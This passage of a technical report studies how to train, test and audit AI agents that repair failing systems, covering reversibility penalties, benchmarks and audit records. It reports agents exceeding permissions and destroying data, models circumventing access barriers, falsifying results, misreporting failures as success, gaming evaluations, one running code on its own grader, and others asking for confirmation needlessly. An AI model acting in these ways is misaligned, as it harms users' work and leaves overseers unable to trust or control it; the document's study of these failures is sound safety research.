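The method aimed to reduce how often a person had to reset the experiment. With this method, a simulated robot that pushed a puck learned its task equally well with half as many manual resets. Another that learned to run near a cliff edge needed about a tenth as many and ended up performing better. But the agent could learn to avoid a dangerous state only after visiting that state or a similar one, so a remediation agent would have to learn on a copy of the system. The method also treated all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot had broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach.

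Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility by training a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. A broken vase always comes after an intact one, so the network predicts that order with high confidence, and the agent treats the change as irreversible. The network can't reliably predict the order for a door that people open and close all day.

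Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* used this estimate in two ways, as a penalty on the reward and as a veto that made the agent choose again until it picked an action that looked reversible enough. An agent with the penalty as its only reward learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The paper reports that the approach also improved results in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out.

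Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that the estimate is always at least half the true chance that the agent will return to the earlier state if it behaves as it normally does. A very low estimate therefore shows that the agent rarely goes back, but not that it can't. Companies almost always install version 2 of a program after version 1, so a network trained on their records might rate the upgrade as irreversible, even though an engineer could roll it back in minutes.

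The order of events can also make an irreversible change look reversible. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out that once an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and come to rest, each moment looks the same as the next, so their order cannot distinguish this permanent failure from a harmless pause.

Their benchmark also tested *Leave no Trace* and similar methods without any manual resets. The harder mistakes were to reverse, the more often agents got permanently stuck. In the hardest version of one navigation task, this happened in nearly every run, but it never happened in a matching version where the agents could escape.

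Shaik and Venkataraman then added a learned safety check that took control when recovery looked unlikely. With a small trap, the check reduced the share of runs that ended stuck from 63% to zero, but with a large trap it reduced the share only from 89% to 88%. On a simulated robot arm, a similar check predicted very well when a block would fall off the table, but it could rarely prevent the fall because the arm could not get in front of the block. A remediation agent that correctly predicts a loss may likewise have no action that would prevent it. In that case, the agent should alert a person at once.

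Being able to undo an action may help more than being able to predict that it is irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combined a reversibility penalty with a rollback in two small test worlds and cut catastrophic failures by over 99%. The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and found that the rollback was essential, while the order-of-events estimate helped only in some settings and did harm without the rollback.

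### Difficulties that remain

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes several difficulties that better learning methods would not solve.

Doing nothing is sometimes an unsafe baseline. An agent driving a car on a motorway would crash if it did nothing. Designers could instead use a policy known to be safe, but someone has to work one out for each system, as engineers do when they choose safe states for an industrial plant.

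Some offsetting is desirable. An agent that leaves the house to go shopping should close the door behind it so that the wind does not knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline with simulated futures penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. A remediation agent that opens temporary network access to fix a server would likewise be penalized for the effects of leaving that access open, even if it later closed it.

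The simulated futures can also make the penalty wrong, because they usually leave out anything the agent would do after its current action. Suppose an agent must stop a refrigeration pump for two minutes to clear a blockage, and plans to restart it afterward. The simulation leaves the pump off, so the agent is penalized for spoiling a warehouse of food.

The size of a change also doesn't show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the agent is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a large amount of harmless oxygen. To distinguish the two, someone has to specify which effects matter, and the penalty was originally meant to avoid that work.

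In systems where small actions have large, unpredictable effects, every action can incur a high impact penalty. The agent then does nothing unless the designers lower the weight on the penalty, and a lower weight may allow real damage. Designers often start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent becomes useful, but the agent may go directly from doing nothing to causing harm.

Sometimes no weight *β* allows a repair that does little damage while preventing one that does a lot. With relative reachability, a repair that earns 1 and loses a single record is worthwhile only if *β* is below 2. But preventing a repair that earns 3 and destroys thousands of records requires a *β* of about 3 or more, because the unweighted penalty for losing everything is only about 1. Assigning a penalty to each lost record, as in the payments example, avoids this conflict.

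### What has carried over to language-model agents

In 2025, impact penalties were still largely confined to simple settings. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that applying them requires observing the state of the world, which an agent working across open-ended systems can't do fully. A remediation agent has logs and measurements but no complete list of what its action changed.

The closest descendant of these penalties changes the agent's choices while it runs instead of changing its training. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use other models to score each possible action and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. This reduced ethical violations in text-based games with little loss of reward. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise. They acknowledge that this suits frequent,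 observable harms better than very rare catastrophes, which include many of the irreversible mistakes an organisation most wants to prevent.

Other recent work also addresses reversibility but does not use a learned penalty. Kang and colleagues search for a way to undo an action using ratings that people wrote beforehand. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, cite Krakovna's and Grinsztajn's work as forerunners, but train small language models on tools labeled with their effects. The models learned to use those tools more safely, but the improvement carried over only partly to tools they had not seen.

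## Training a language-model agent to prefer reversible fixes

Developers usually teach language-model agents caution by a more direct method than impact penalties. They write down how the model should behave, give it practice tasks, and reward it when it behaves as described.

### Writing down the principle

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Each document describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company teaches the Model Spec by taking the model through many varied examples of its principles in practice. (A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with it.)

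OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that an agent that shares files with people should distinguish its own work from the user's, protect the user's changes by default and recover from its mistakes.

A remediation agent also needs a principle for choosing between fixes, such as: "Choose the fix with the least expected harm, counting permanent losses and delay. Save a copy before any destructive step, unless copying would do more harm than it could prevent. If you lack permission, ask, and meanwhile limit the damage in ways you are allowed to." The rule "prefer reversible actions" is too simple, because an agent following it would roll back the payments release even when the database is probably corrupted and the corruption is spreading.

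An agent may break a written rule, as one did when it deleted PocketOS's database, so developers also train agents to prefer reversible fixes.

### Training an agent to keep a user's edits

OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made while the model was working. Suppose a model has changed three files when the user edits a fourth. If the model treats the unfamiliar edit as a mistake and resets the whole folder, it erases the user's work.

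OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a training task for this problem. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned a reward for not reverting them. OpenAI used the same method for the next two coding models, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

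OpenAI also built a test that scores models from 0 to 1 on preserving users' changes and avoiding destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88.

These scores don't show how much the training helped, because they compare different models rather than the same model with and without it. The biggest rise came with GPT-5.3-Codex, although its two predecessors had received the same kind of training. OpenAI also added instructions to its Codex software for that model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing, which may explain part of the rise.

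### Undoing only its own work

A remediation agent must also be able to undo a failed repair without erasing an engineer's later work. OpenAI tested a similar skill by having models undo their own changes after a long task while preserving a simulated user's work, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for four models on both counts.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work while undoing |
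|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on the second, so learning to leave a user's edits alone evidently did not teach it to separate those edits from its own when it had to undo something.

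OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 on the undoing task, and both did better than earlier models. The training probably helped, although these models also differ from the earlier ones in other ways. Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower, but the result is still a reason to leave undoing to separate software that records each change, as STRATUS does.

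### Avoiding damage and finishing the job

An agent that does nothing would get a perfect score for avoiding damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore adds a second measure. A run counts as a success only if the model finishes a difficult task correctly without overwriting data it should have kept. Dividing the second score by the first gives the share of harmless runs in which the model also finished the task correctly.

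| Model | No overwriting | No overwriting and a correct result | Correct results among harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and GPT-5.5 both succeeded in 44% of runs, but Sol overwrote data in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. In the remaining runs, 39% for Sol and 44% for GPT-5.5, the model did no damage but failed to finish the task correctly. Sol is therefore the worse choice wherever losing data does more harm than leaving a task undone. An unfinished repair is also harmful during an outage, so a developer needs to measure both kinds of failure.

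The comparison may not be quite fair to Sol. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to work without those instructions so that the models could act more independently.

The test also covers only one way of losing data. GPT-5.6 deleted users' personal folders, for example, without meeting any conflicting edit.

### Destructive actions by GPT-6 Astra

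For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports destructive actions in a different test, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The models worked in realistic office software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files or records made mistakes easy. GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9% and Astra at 0.0%. Both rates were zero when OpenAI gave the models a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval.

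The policy did not reduce service disruption, the category closest to a harmful repair. Sol's rate was 0.8% without the policy and 1.0% with it, and Astra's was 0.0% and 0.3%. Differences this small may be due to chance.

Every task in the test could be finished safely, so the results cannot show whether Astra would take a destructive step when that is the right choice, as restoring the payments backup sometimes is.

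### A proposed training task for repairs

OpenAI's editing task teaches an agent to protect other people's work but does not require it to find the cause of a fault. The following design, which is an untested proposal, adds that requirement. Each training run takes place in a simulated service and has six steps:

1. The simulator picks the true cause at random and hides it from the agent. Sometimes it picks a cause that is missing from the agent's list.
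2. It produces logs and measurements that fit more than one cause. Because the designers set the odds, they can calculate how likely each cause is given the evidence.
3. The agent investigates, then states its probability for each cause before it first changes anything.
4. The agent applies a fix, and can try another if the first one fails.
5. The simulation continues after the repair, for example through the next business day, so that delayed damage has time to appear.
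6. A program scores the run from the final state of the simulated service, ignoring the agent's own account of what it did.

The reward could be

*F* − *D* − *c* × *T* − *k* × *E*

*F* is 1 if the fault is gone and 0 otherwise. *D* is the lasting damage, in the same units as *F*. *T* is the time to recovery, and *E* is the error in the stated probabilities. The designers choose the weights *c* and *k*.

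For *E*, the designers can square the gap between each stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for the actual cause and 0 for the others. An agent does best under this rule by stating the probabilities it believes. If a cause has a 70% chance of being the actual one, stating 0.70 gives an average squared error of 0.21 for that cause, and stating 0.95 gives about 0.27. The rule therefore discourages the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. The penalty for time keeps the agent from testing endlessly to improve its estimate.

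An agent could still learn to state good probabilities and then ignore them when choosing a fix. The designers can check for this by calculating which fix would be best under the agent's stated probabilities and comparing it with the one the agent chose.

### How large the penalty should be

Suppose an irreversible fix succeeds 90% of the time and a reversible one 85% of the time. If the agent gets one attempt and a reward of 1 for success, its average reward is 0.90 with the irreversible fix and 0.85 with the reversible one. Training on success alone would therefore teach the agent to choose the irreversible fix.

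Suppose the irreversible fix causes a permanent loss 10% of the time, and each loss subtracts a penalty *P* from the agent's reward. The average reward for the irreversible fix is then 0.90 − 0.1*P*, which is less than the reversible fix's 0.85 when *P* is above 0.5. With a penalty of 1, the average is 0.80 and the agent learns to prefer the reversible fix.

The penalty *P* must exceed the difference in success rates divided by the chance of a loss. If the loss occurs only 1% of the time, *P* has to be above 5. Rare losses are also hard to learn from, since an agent that tries the fix 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing one. Designers who know the chance of a loss can instead apply the average penalty, here 0.01*P*, to every attempt.

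The number of attempts also matters. If the agent can try the other fix after a failure, and the two fixes succeed independently, either order repairs the fault 98.5% of the time. But if the agent starts with the reversible fix, it risks the permanent loss only in the 15% of runs where that fix fails, instead of in every run. This lowers the chance of the loss from 10% to 1.5%, so if a second attempt takes no time, any penalty above zero is enough to make the reversible fix the better first choice. This advantage doesn't appear in training runs that end after one attempt.

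These thresholds are only the smallest penalties that change the agent's choice. The penalty should reflect how much harm the loss would do, because a much larger one would teach the agent to avoid irreversible fixes even when they are needed.

### Including cases where the irreversible fix is right

If the reversible fix is best in every training run, the agent can get the maximum score by always choosing it, without learning to diagnose anything. To see what this would cost in the payments example, suppose corruption would do $300,000 in extra damage, and the chance of corruption is 0.3 in half the runs and 0.6 in the other half.

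| What the agent does first | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always rolls back the release | 239 |
| Always restores the backup | 222.75 |
| Rolls back at 0.3 and restores at 0.6 | 191.5 |

An agent that always chose the reversible fix would do worse than one that always chose the irreversible fix. To do best, an agent would have to use the evidence to choose between the two.

The two kinds of case should differ only in the evidence that matters. Otherwise the agent may learn to avoid commands with "delete" in their names. In some runs a deletion should be harmless because a tested copy exists, and in others a rollback should be destructive because the older software cannot read newer records.

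Some runs should also contain several incidents in a row, with different permissions for each. OpenAI tested always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra that had to work out from context what each new task allowed. The agent went moderately beyond its permission in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of these violations was severe.

### How the training can fail

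The reward for fixing a fault can outweigh the training in caution. In another of OpenAI's tests, models were supposed to respect a barrier, such as denied access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI left out the other safeguards it uses in practice. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

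*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes the main alignment concern with that model as dangerous or destructive actions taken in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic still considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, and its methods are harder for people to check.

Rewarding the agent for stopping and reporting the problem accurately can reduce this pressure. Suppose fixing the fault earns 1, a forbidden workaround would fix it 60% of the time, and the grader detects half of all workarounds. If stopping earns nothing, the penalty for a detected workaround must be above 1.2 to make stopping the better choice. If stopping with an accurate report earns 0.5, the penalty only has to be above 0.2. The agent should earn that reward only when it had no permitted fix,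 or it will learn to hand over easy repairs.

Wrong labels can also cause failure. If the designers mark an irreversible action as restorable, the agent receives no penalty for the loss and learns to take the action freely. The review of Waghmare and Sufi's registry suggests that such errors are likely. Measuring damage in the simulated service avoids relying on labels, but a simulator also misses losses that its designers did not think of. In the one-attempt example with a penalty of 1, the agent would prefer the irreversible fix again if the simulator recorded fewer than half of the losses.

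The agent may also learn to ask permission for everything. This is the best strategy in training if asking carries no penalty and a simulated engineer always knows the answer. OpenAI tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation alongside deceptive behaviours, and had earlier found such requests in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

Penalizing the agent for the delay would discourage needless questions. If approval takes ten minutes and the outage costs $1,000 a minute, each question costs $10,000. That is twice the cost of a $5,000 rollback, but asking before restoring the backup would be worthwhile if the engineer had more than a 5% chance of preventing the needless loss of $200,000 in records. The simulated engineer should sometimes answer late, answer wrongly or not answer at all, as real engineers do during an outage.

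Developers can leave some rules about when an agent needs permission to be set after training. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It now trains models to follow the confirmation policy in their instructions, with OpenAI's own rules for high-risk actions taking priority. An organisation using a remediation agent trained this way could require approval for backup restorations, then relax the rule for databases with a tested copy, without retraining the model.

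## Testing an agent before deployment

A trained agent may prefer reversible fixes for good reasons, or it may only have learned to pass its training tasks. OpenAI's tests of whether a model overwrites a user's edits don't show which, because the model isn't choosing between repairs. Incident benchmarks are a closer test. Researchers break a running system, give an agent time to repair it and check the result.

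### When a healthy service is not enough

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 such problems, some adapted from AIOpsLab and ITBench, the two benchmarks used to test STRATUS. In all three benchmarks, agents diagnose and repair faults in live test applications.

The benchmarks judge repairs differently. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is up afterwards, in ITBench if the alert clears, and in SREGym if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. The paper found no check in any of the three for lost data or changes to unrelated parts of the system.

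A harmful repair can therefore pass the test. If the payments agent fixed a corrupted database by restoring last night's backup, it would get the same score whether or not it had copied the damaged database first.

Passing a test is also weak evidence that an agent diagnosed the fault correctly. When agents in SREGym got the diagnosis wrong, they still repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some matched a familiar symptom to a fix that happened to work, and others kept trying fixes until one worked.

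### Incident-Arena

Fu and colleagues built a stricter test with 20 tasks on three applications: an online-shop platform, business-management software and a workplace messaging service. The fault may be a bad setting, a problem that develops while the system runs, or a small change to the program itself. Some tasks allow only a few diagnostic and repair commands, while others let the agent look inside selected components or rebuild one service. The time limit is an hour.

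A repair must pass two checks. The outcome check measures errors, delays and completed work for three minutes of continuing traffic. The safety check restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also confirms that the agent changed only permitted settings and left protected data intact. The researchers verified that a reference repair passes every task and that doing nothing fails.

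Another experiment used a fault that came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success because a single test had worked before the fault returned. The outcome check rejected all 11 reports.

Ten models made 3,000 attempts in total. The table shows each model's average results across all its reasoning settings and how many of its failures the researchers attributed mainly to a forbidden change.

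| Model | Runs passed | Failures attributed to a forbidden change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 31% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 19% |

Most models ran in their own developer's agent software, which may explain some of the differences.

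Fu and colleagues classified 1,948 failures, but the pass rates imply 1,861, so the totals are not exact. Of the classified failures, 448 involved a forbidden change and 782 a repair that did not last. A run can count in both groups. The researchers could identify the setting in 439 of the forbidden changes. In 261 of these, the agent had altered a subsystem other than the faulty one, and in 51 it had altered protected database settings.

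Many agents made a correct repair and then spoiled it with further changes. In 1,638 runs, the agent made every change in the reference repair, but 672 of those runs failed, 329 of them on safety. Some agents moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time, and others fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far. Agents that stopped after completing the reference repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that continued. Part of that gap may arise because agents keep making changes when a repair doesn't seem to be working.

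These results are good evidence about whether agents stay within limits, but weaker evidence about whether they weigh reversibility. Any forbidden change fails the run, even if an engineer could reverse it in seconds. Every task also contains a fault, so the benchmark cannot test whether an agent would "repair" a healthy system.

### SRE-Marathon

Operators often face several faults at once, with only a stream of alerts to guide them. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) recreated these conditions by injecting about 60 faults over an hour, drawn from a catalogue of 700, with around six active at a time. They started the agent every two minutes and allowed it up to 110 seconds to read the alerts, report incidents and act.

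The agent has 19 tools. Ten only read information, one files reports, and eight are for repairs such as restarting, rolling back or patching a service. Seven of the eight repair tools require the agent to name an incident it has already reported. Any attempt to read secrets, delete the test environment or edit the benchmark's rules halves the final score.

For each fault, an agent earns a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, a third for also identifying the service and the cause, and the last third for repairing it in time. The researchers remove each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and an agent that hasn't repaired it by then gets no credit for the repair.

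One evaluation tested ten methods, nine of them with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, but one made 35% of its changes outside the services affected by the incident it was working on.

Tian and colleagues also compared the harm to users with and without an agent acting. Users were worse off with the agent in seven of the 19 combinations of method and model. The worst combination caused 50% more failed or slow requests than doing nothing, even though it kept 98.5% of its changes within the affected services. Restricting which services an agent may change therefore does not make its repairs safe.

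Each of these figures is an average of only three runs, and neither model is among the strongest available. The faults also disappear by themselves, so waiting does less harm than it would in a real outage. Even so, any test of a remediation agent would benefit from a comparison with doing nothing, because it shows harm that a repair rate does not measure.

### Replaying real work

Models often recognise a benchmark as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reduce this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by reusing real conversations. They cut off a past conversation at a chosen point and have the new model write the next response in place of the old model's. After release, OpenAI can make the same measurements on real traffic to check the forecast. The Decoder reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted the direction of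 error trends 92% of the time.

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because its commands change files and other systems. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the results of those commands, with a reconstruction of the code as it stood at the time. A monitor then grades the behaviour of the new model being tested from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Severity 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

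OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It showed the size of the increase only on a graph. It saw a similar rise when its own staff used Sol, which supports the forecast. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one.

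To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated run 42% of the time, compared with the about 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

OpenAI later replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The monitor gave Astra 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 (0.135%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags.

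The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, including misuse of passwords, so they don't measure how often Astra would choose a destructive repair. An organisation could estimate that better by replaying its own past incidents up to the moment before the first repair. The simulator would then have to predict how the system responds to a repair that nobody tried, which is much harder than imitating a file search.

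### Asking too little and asking too much

OpenAI also tests whether models ask for confirmation when they should. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for a general set of actions. In the office-software test described earlier, OpenAI found that the confirmation policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%.

A model that asked before every step would also do well on these tests. OpenAI built tasks in which the instructions are clear and no rule requires approval, so asking is needless. It used them to test whether a monitor could detect needless asking from the model's reasoning, but its report on GPT-5.6 does not give how often models ask. For a remediation agent, a developer should publish how often the agent asks needlessly and how often it acts when it should have asked, both measured on the same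 set of incidents, because a change that improves one rate can easily worsen the other.

Asking for permission helps only if the agent waits for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges that tempted it to attack systems outside the task. According to OpenAI, Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). Some test incidents should therefore include an approver who never responds.

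### Metagaming

OpenAI uses the term metagaming for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI says developers can treat such results much like those from a test the model saw in training.

Suppose an agent needlessly destroys data in 5% of real incidents. If it recognises 40% of its test incidents as tests and avoids needless destruction in all of those, the test will show a rate of only 3%.

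In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But across Apollo's tests, 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, included a statement in the reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

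OpenAI separately counts cases where a model's reasoning about grading appears to have shaped the behaviour under test, which it calls oversight gaming, because a model may think about grading without changing what it does. Another model identifies these cases by reading the tested model's written reasoning, so it misses anything the tested model leaves out. This method is less reliable for Astra than for Sol because Astra can better control its written reasoning.

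Models can also attack the test itself. An early version of Incident-Arena mistakenly omitted some requirements for submitting a repair. Claude Opus 5 responded by running its own code on the component that graded it.

### A test that isolates the preference

A test of whether an agent weighs reversibility sensibly has to vary reversibility while holding everything else constant. In the nearest precedent, Clark and colleagues varied the evidence instead, running the same faults with and without unrelated disturbances. The disturbances lowered the correct-diagnosis rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 72.6% to 62.6% but barely changed its repair rate.

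The following design, an untested proposal, extends the idea to three factors. In every run the payments service returns the same errors, caused by either a bad release or a corrupted database. The designers vary:

- The evidence. The logs put the chance of corruption at either 0.3 or 0.6, and the database is corrupted in that share of the runs.
- Reversibility. In half the runs, the agent can copy the database before restoring the backup. The copy costs 3 and cuts the loss from an unnecessary restoration from 200 to 20.
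- The cost of delay. If the database is corrupted and the agent rolls back the release first, the corruption does either no extra damage or 300 of it.

The other costs are the same as before. The table gives the average cost of each choice in thousands of dollars.

| Chance of corruption | Copy possible | Extra damage | Roll back first | Restore first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 0 | 71 | 223.5 | Roll back |
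| 0.6 | No | 0 | 137 | 222 | Roll back |
| 0.3 | No | 300 | 161 | 223.5 | Roll back |
| 0.6 | No | 300 | 317 | 222 | Restore |
| 0.3 | Yes | 0 | 71 | 100.5 | Roll back |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0 | 137 | 153 | Roll back |
| 0.3 | Yes | 300 | 161 | 100.5 | Restore |
| 0.6 | Yes | 300 | 317 | 153 | Restore |

A good agent's choices change with all three factors. When corruption spreads and no copy is possible, the agent should switch from rolling back to restoring as the evidence rises from 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.3, it should make the same switch if a copy becomes possible. At 0.6 without a copy, it should restore first only if the corruption spreads.

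Designers should score each choice against the evidence the agent had, because a sensible choice can still turn out badly. They should also measure how much each wrong choice adds to the cost, instead of counting wrong choices. An agent that always rolls back is right in five of the eight cases and one that always restores is right in three, yet their average costs are almost equal, at 171.5 and 174.8. An agent that chose correctly every time would have an average cost of 131.6.

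As in the proposed training task, the agent should state its probabilities before it changes anything. If it says 0.3 when the logs support 0.6 and then rolls back, the diagnosis is wrong, but the agent's preference between the two fixes may still be sound. The designers must also rule out pausing payments and calling an engineer, since either could be better than both fixes.

Testing the agent at more levels of evidence would show how strongly it avoids irreversible fixes. If corruption is spreading and there is no copy, the agent should switch to restoring at a probability of about 0.42. An agent that reports accurate probabilities but waits until 0.6 accepts up to 95 in extra average loss to avoid restoring first.

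With 50 runs of each case, or 400 in total, the designers could estimate the rate at which the agent chooses each fix to within about 14 percentage points. They should vary the company, the wording and the layout of the logs between runs, so that the agent is less likely to recognise the incident as a test.

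## Auditing an agent in service

A test covers only the incidents its designers thought of, so an organisation also has to check what its agent does when repairing live systems. An auditor needs to reconstruct each decision, judge whether it followed the organisation's rules, and find out who or what was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the record must cover the circumstances of an action, including earlier attempts that a gate refused, and that any later tampering must be detectable.

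### The decision record

An ordinary log might show that the agent restored a database at 02:18, but not which causes it had considered or what else it could have done. *Brain API* (2026) compared a fuller decision record with the log of a gate that admits or rejects one proposed action at a time. The fuller record contained answers to all six of the paper's audit questions, such as what else the system had considered, while the log contained answers to only two. The comparison was bound to favour the fuller record, because such a gate never receives the alternatives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends logging the plans an agent rejected.

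Suppose that in the payments example, the database has a 0.6 chance of being corrupted based on the evidence, any corruption would spread, and the agent can copy the database before restoring the backup. A completed record might look like this, with costs in thousands of dollars.

| Written | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Causes considered | Corrupted database 0.6, bad release 0.4, anything else 0 |
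| Before | Action chosen | Copy the database, then restore last night's backup (average cost 153) |
| Before | Alternatives rejected | Roll back the release first (317); pause payments, then roll back (167); restore without a copy (222) |
| Before | Reversibility rating | R1 while the copy exists and payments stay off, otherwise R4 |
| Before | Snapshot | Copy PAY-0217, stored where the agent cannot delete it |
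| Before | Approval | Duty manager at 02:16, for this database and this backup only |
| Before | Test of success | Payment errors below 1% by 02:35 |
| After | Outcome | Errors continued; the database was sound and the release was at fault |
| After | Undo | Tried at 02:36; the agent put the copy back and all the day's records matched |

An auditor can recalculate the expected losses from the stated probabilities and confirm that the agent chose the option with the lowest one. The auditor can also check that the logs supported the probability of 0.6, that the copy existed before the restoration began, and that the agent restored the database the manager had approved. The auditor should ask why the agent gave "anything else" a probability of zero, because the errors could have had a cause the agent hadn't listed.

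Each of these checks depends on a particular field in the record. A record that omits the snapshot cannot show whether the agent obeyed a rule to copy the database first. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable, and note that logging more events does not help if every entry lacks the field the rule depends on. Waghmare and Sufi require the record to identify the snapshot whenever an action's rating depends on one.

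The agent should not be able to edit its own record. A simple protection is a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletions. A stronger one adds to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so a changed entry no longer matches the code in the next one. Digital signatures let an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action and writing a tamper-evident record before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a repair that takes minutes.

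### Why the agent must write its reasons first

An agent that records its probabilities after a repair can adjust them to fit the result. If the repair works, the agent may record 0.9 for a diagnosis it had given 0.6, and the auditor can no longer tell whether the diagnosis was sound or lucky. An agent that crashes halfway through a repair may leave no record unless it wrote one at the start.

An agent may judge an action less accurately once it has committed to it, even before seeing the result. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that one reason agents are overconfident is that they tend to justify an action they have chosen instead of criticising it. Kaddour and colleagues asked models to predict success either before anyone attempted a software fix or after seeing the finished fix. The earlier predictions separated successes from failures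 slightly better for all three models, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In one case, a model gave a task a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible-looking fix, but the fix failed.

A reason written in advance is only evidence of why the agent acted. The model may leave out what influenced it, or give an explanation that is plausible but wrong. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tried to install software and gain extra privileges without permission. The agent first reported a technical failure caused by a missing component. Under structured questioning, it described the same event much more explicitly as a breach of policy. This was a single incident, but it supports asking an agent specific questions instead of accepting its first account.

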